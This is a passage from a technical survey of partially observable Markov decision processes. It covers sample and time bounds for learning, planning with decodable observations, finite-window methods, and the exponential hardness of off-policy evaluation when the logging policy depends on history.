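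The first estimates are poor because the first policies miss some states, so BaSeCAMP repeats the process. In every round, either the policies explore well enough, or some state at some step gets enough visits for the first time. The second case can happen at most HS times, which is 200 in the running example. Finally, the algorithm computes the best policy for each round's model, plays all of these policies, and keeps the one with the highest average reward.

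With high probability the result is ε-optimal, and both the number of episodes and the running time are at most (OA)^(CL), with

L = min( log(HSO/(εγ))/γ⁴, log²(HSO/(εγ))/γ² ).

The numbers of states and steps appear only inside the logarithm, so doubling the number of states barely lengthens the window. The numbers of observations and actions are the base of the power. The constant γ has the largest effect, since halving it makes the window roughly four to sixteen times as long.

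With γ = 0.2, the formula gives a window of about 2,600 steps for the running example, whose episodes have only 20. Even with a perfect gauge, the window would have to be eight or nine steps, and 200^8.5 is about 4 × 10^19. The theorem helps only when episodes are much longer than the window. For an example of this size, it is useful for showing how the required resources grow.

OMLE needs polynomially many episodes for the same class of POMDPs, fewer than BaSeCAMP, but takes longer to run. Golowich and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can use polynomially many episodes and run in quasi-polynomial time. Cai and colleagues show that it can if the learner sees the hidden states during training.

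| Learner, for γ-observable POMDPs | Episodes | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| OMLE, by listing models | polynomial | exponential |
| BaSeCAMP | quasi-polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Hidden states visible during training | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |

Cai and colleagues point out that access to the states is not enough by itself. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, which receives the states after each episode, plans in an estimated model every round. Early on, that model may be wrong about rarely visited states and may not be observable even if the true POMDP is.

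The running time can't improve much. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues prove that no algorithm can plan in γ-observable POMDPs in time

(SAHO)^(o(log(SAHO/ε)/γ)),

where the small o means an exponent that grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. Learning is at least as hard, because anyone who knows the model can simulate the episodes. The upper and lower bounds still differ in the power of γ.

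### Planning without forgetting

A short description is also possible without forgetting. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call an emission matrix *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. This differs from the m-step decodability described earlier, where recent observations determine the state with certainty. The baby that may be hungry, sated or teething is not observable at all, but a suitable random rule guesses each of its three states correctly with probability 0.46.

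Ten such guesses in a row are all wrong with probability 0.54^10, or about 0.2 percent. An agent that knew which recent guess was right could compute its belief from there and ignore everything before. It does not know, so it keeps track of the probability that each of the last few guesses was the latest right one. Dobson and colleagues show that this summary is enough for planning in time

(C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ · log(C₃H/ε)/ρ),

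multiplied by a polynomial, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants.

Every γ-observable matrix is ρ-decodable with ρ of order γ², so the exponent grows like 1/γ² with only one logarithm. The same holds for α, the smallest singular value, although the initial belief can then affect later beliefs for a number of steps proportional to S. The best ρ for a given matrix is easy to compute, but finding the best γ is NP-hard.

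But decodability does not guarantee that learning takes few episodes. In the blank combination lock with two hidden states, guessing the state by coin toss is right half the time, so ρ is 1/2. Planning is easy once the lock is known, but learning it takes on the order of A^(H−1) episodes.

### Windows from a single run

A simpler way to learn the window model is to act at random for one long run and count how often each window follows another. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, analyze this method for discounted rewards. They assume that every transition has probability at least p and that every observation has probability at least q in every state. For windows of m observations, the number of steps that suffices is of order

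(A/q)^(2m) · m²/(S²p²ε²),

ignoring logarithms. Earlier analyses had implied a rate of 1/ε⁴ for a fixed window.

A longer run does not remove the error from ignoring everything before the window. The bound on this error shrinks like (1 − Spq)^(m−1). To reach higher accuracy the learner needs a longer window, and the overall number of steps grows like 1/ε^(2+η), with

η = 2 log(A/q) / log(1/(1 − Spq)).

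The running example has 50 readings and ten states, so q is at most 0.02 and p at most 0.1. Even at these maximum values, the window must be about 115 steps long before (1 − Spq)^(m−1) falls below 0.1, and η is above 500.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also ran the method on a small problem with two hidden states and an action that checks the state with 95 percent accuracy. For windows of one to five steps, the learned policies approached the best policy of that window length as the run got longer. The theorem's bound on the window error is close to its maximum for this problem, so the bound does not explain this success.

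Like the similar assumption of Russo and colleagues, the lower limit p excludes the crying baby problem. In exchange, the observations do not have to be revealing, because the transitions also help reduce the effect of old history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the window approach to agents that must also keep a cost below a limit. Ignoring old history distorts the estimated cost, so planning with a stricter limit can help.

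### Learning from someone else's data

Suppose the factory has records of past maintenance and wants to know how well a new maintenance policy would do before trying it. This is off-policy evaluation, which the algorithm for latent MDPs also uses, but here the learner cannot collect more data. The policy that collected the data is called the *logger*, and the policy to evaluate is called the *target*.

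A learner that chooses its own actions can tell two models apart by playing a policy for which they make different predictions. With logged data, a learner cannot distinguish models that make the same predictions for everything the logger is likely to do, even if their predictions about the target are completely different. So the logged data must cover whatever matters for the target.

Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, measure this with three constants:

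- C_A is small if the logger takes every action with a reasonable probability after every history.
- C_H is small if the logger's histories lead to beliefs that vary in every direction.
- C_F is small if the observations and actions that follow under the logger distinguish the hidden states.

The learner fits the most likely model to the data, after discarding candidates that are not revealing, and then simulates the target policy in it. Zhang and Jiang prove that the number of episodes this takes is polynomial in H, the constants and the logarithm of the number of candidate models, in three of four cases:

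| Logger | One observation is revealing | Only longer futures are revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the current observation | polynomial | polynomial |
| Uses its history | polynomial | open in 2025 |

The simulation is essential. Suppose the logger chooses left or right at random, and two target policies differ only after a long sequence of lefts. A method that looks up the targets' choices only on recorded histories cannot distinguish the two until that sequence appears in the data, which takes on the order of 2^H episodes, even if the method knows the model. Simulating the targets reveals the difference immediately.

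Zhang and Jiang conjectured that the open case was intractable, and two independent papers confirmed this in autumn 2026.

### A reset that erases the evidence

*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) constructs two POMDPs with four actions and at most four states per step. The hidden state contains a bit, and the last observation shows this bit, which is also the reward.

Two of the actions are "preserve" actions. At the first step they create the bit, and after that they leave it alone. The two models differ only in how likely the created bit is to be 1:

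| | First preserve action | Second preserve action |
|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The other two actions are resets, which replace the bit with a new one. In both models, the new bit is 1 with probability 0.1 under one action and 0.9 under the other. A noisy reading of the new bit follows. Before the first reset, all observations except the last are blank.

The target policy picks one of the preserve actions at random and never resets. Its value is 0.25 in model 0 and 0.75 in model 1. The logging policy takes a preserve action with probability 1/4 at every step and otherwise resets.

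Once the logger resets, the old bit is gone, and the new bit and everything after it have the same distribution in both models. An episode therefore helps distinguish the models only if the logger preserves the bit at all H − 1 steps, which has probability 1/4^(H−1). With 20 steps, that is about one episode in 270 billion. Luo and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 5 × 10^10 episodes of this length, every estimator misses the target's value by more than 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two models. This holds even if the learner knows both models completely and only has to decide between them.

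The three constants still stay bounded for every horizon, with C_A equal to 8, C_H below 113 and C_F below 245. The revealing constant is bounded because the logger remembers the label of its first action or of its latest reset, and prefers the reset with the same label. When the bit is 1, the remembered label is usually 1 too, so the logger is more likely to choose the reset that produces a new 1, and the next reading tends to match the old bit.

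But this link arises from the logger's choices, and the log already contains the actions that determine the logger's memory. Once a learner has seen those actions, the reading after a reset adds no information about the old bit. The revealing constant doesn't account for this because it averages over everything the logger might remember in a given state. In one three-step example, the averaged calculation predicts a final 1 with probability 0.388, while the true probability after that particular history is 0.300. If the logger uses only the current observation, the two calculations always agree.

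Jajoo (2026) gives a simpler example, with two hidden states and three actions, in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, and checked the main proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The number of logged episodes needed grows like 1.5^H. With 24 steps, the best possible estimator needs 143,982 logged episodes to be right 90 percent of the time. If the learner could run the target policy, seven episodes would be enough.

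### What calibration restores

Luo and colleagues also ask which extra measurements would help the learner. They let a single unknown number θ shift all the first-step probabilities, so the target's value is 0.45 + θ. From the log alone, estimating this value to within ε takes on the order of 4^(H−1)/ε² episodes.

Suppose a sensor can read the bit at the second step, before any reset erases it. If the learner knows how reliable the sensor is, using it in a fixed share of episodes reduces the number of episodes needed to the order of 1/ε², whatever the horizon.

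If the sensor has an unknown bias, early readings alone do not help. A high share of ones could mean that θ is large or that the sensor leans towards 1, and the number of episodes is exponential again. But the learner knows how the reset bits are distributed. Readings taken just after a reset therefore show the sensor's bias, although they contain no information about θ. If the learner takes on average u early readings and v calibration readings per episode, the number of episodes is of order

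1 / (ε² · [4^(−(H−1)) + uv/(u + v)]).

With u = v = 0.1, the second term is 0.05, and about 20/ε² episodes suffice, up to constant factors. If either kind of reading is missing, the second term is zero and only the exponentially small term remains.

Luo and colleagues also give a condition under which the log alone is enough. Every candidate model must have a function of future observations and actions whose average equals the target's future reward, for every hidden state and after every history. If these functions also have moderate variance and the other coverage constants are bounded, a polynomial number of episodes suffices. In a related hard pair with eight actions, a function that meets the condition only on average over histories has moderate variance, but one that meets it after every history has variance that grows like 4^H.

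### Stable policies

The simplest general method treats every history as a state, so the logger has to cover up to (OA)^H histories, about 10^46 in the running example. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) reduces this number by grouping histories that lead to similar beliefs, so the data have to cover only the groups.

The grouping works if the target policy is *stable*, meaning that similar beliefs lead to similar action probabilities and similar future rewards. Zhu and Lu argue that this excludes few policies worth evaluating. The value of the best policy is always stable, since it changes by at most the largest possible total reward times the distance between the beliefs. For other policies, the stability constants can be exponentially large, in which case the method offers no improvement.

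In a second version, the groups consist of histories with the same last T steps. Both the logger and the target must nearly forget what happened earlier, but the POMDP itself need not. In the worst case the data must cover (OA)^T windows, which is 40,000 for the running example with T = 2. The error also falls more slowly, like n^(−1/4) in the number n of episodes, so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes instead of 1/ε².

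These bounds are consistent with the exponential lower bounds because the loggers in the hard examples are not forgetful. They remember their latest reset, however long ago it was. Jajoo notes that two histories can end in the same long run of state-preserving actions and still leave the logger with different memories, so no short window of recent history determines what it will do next.
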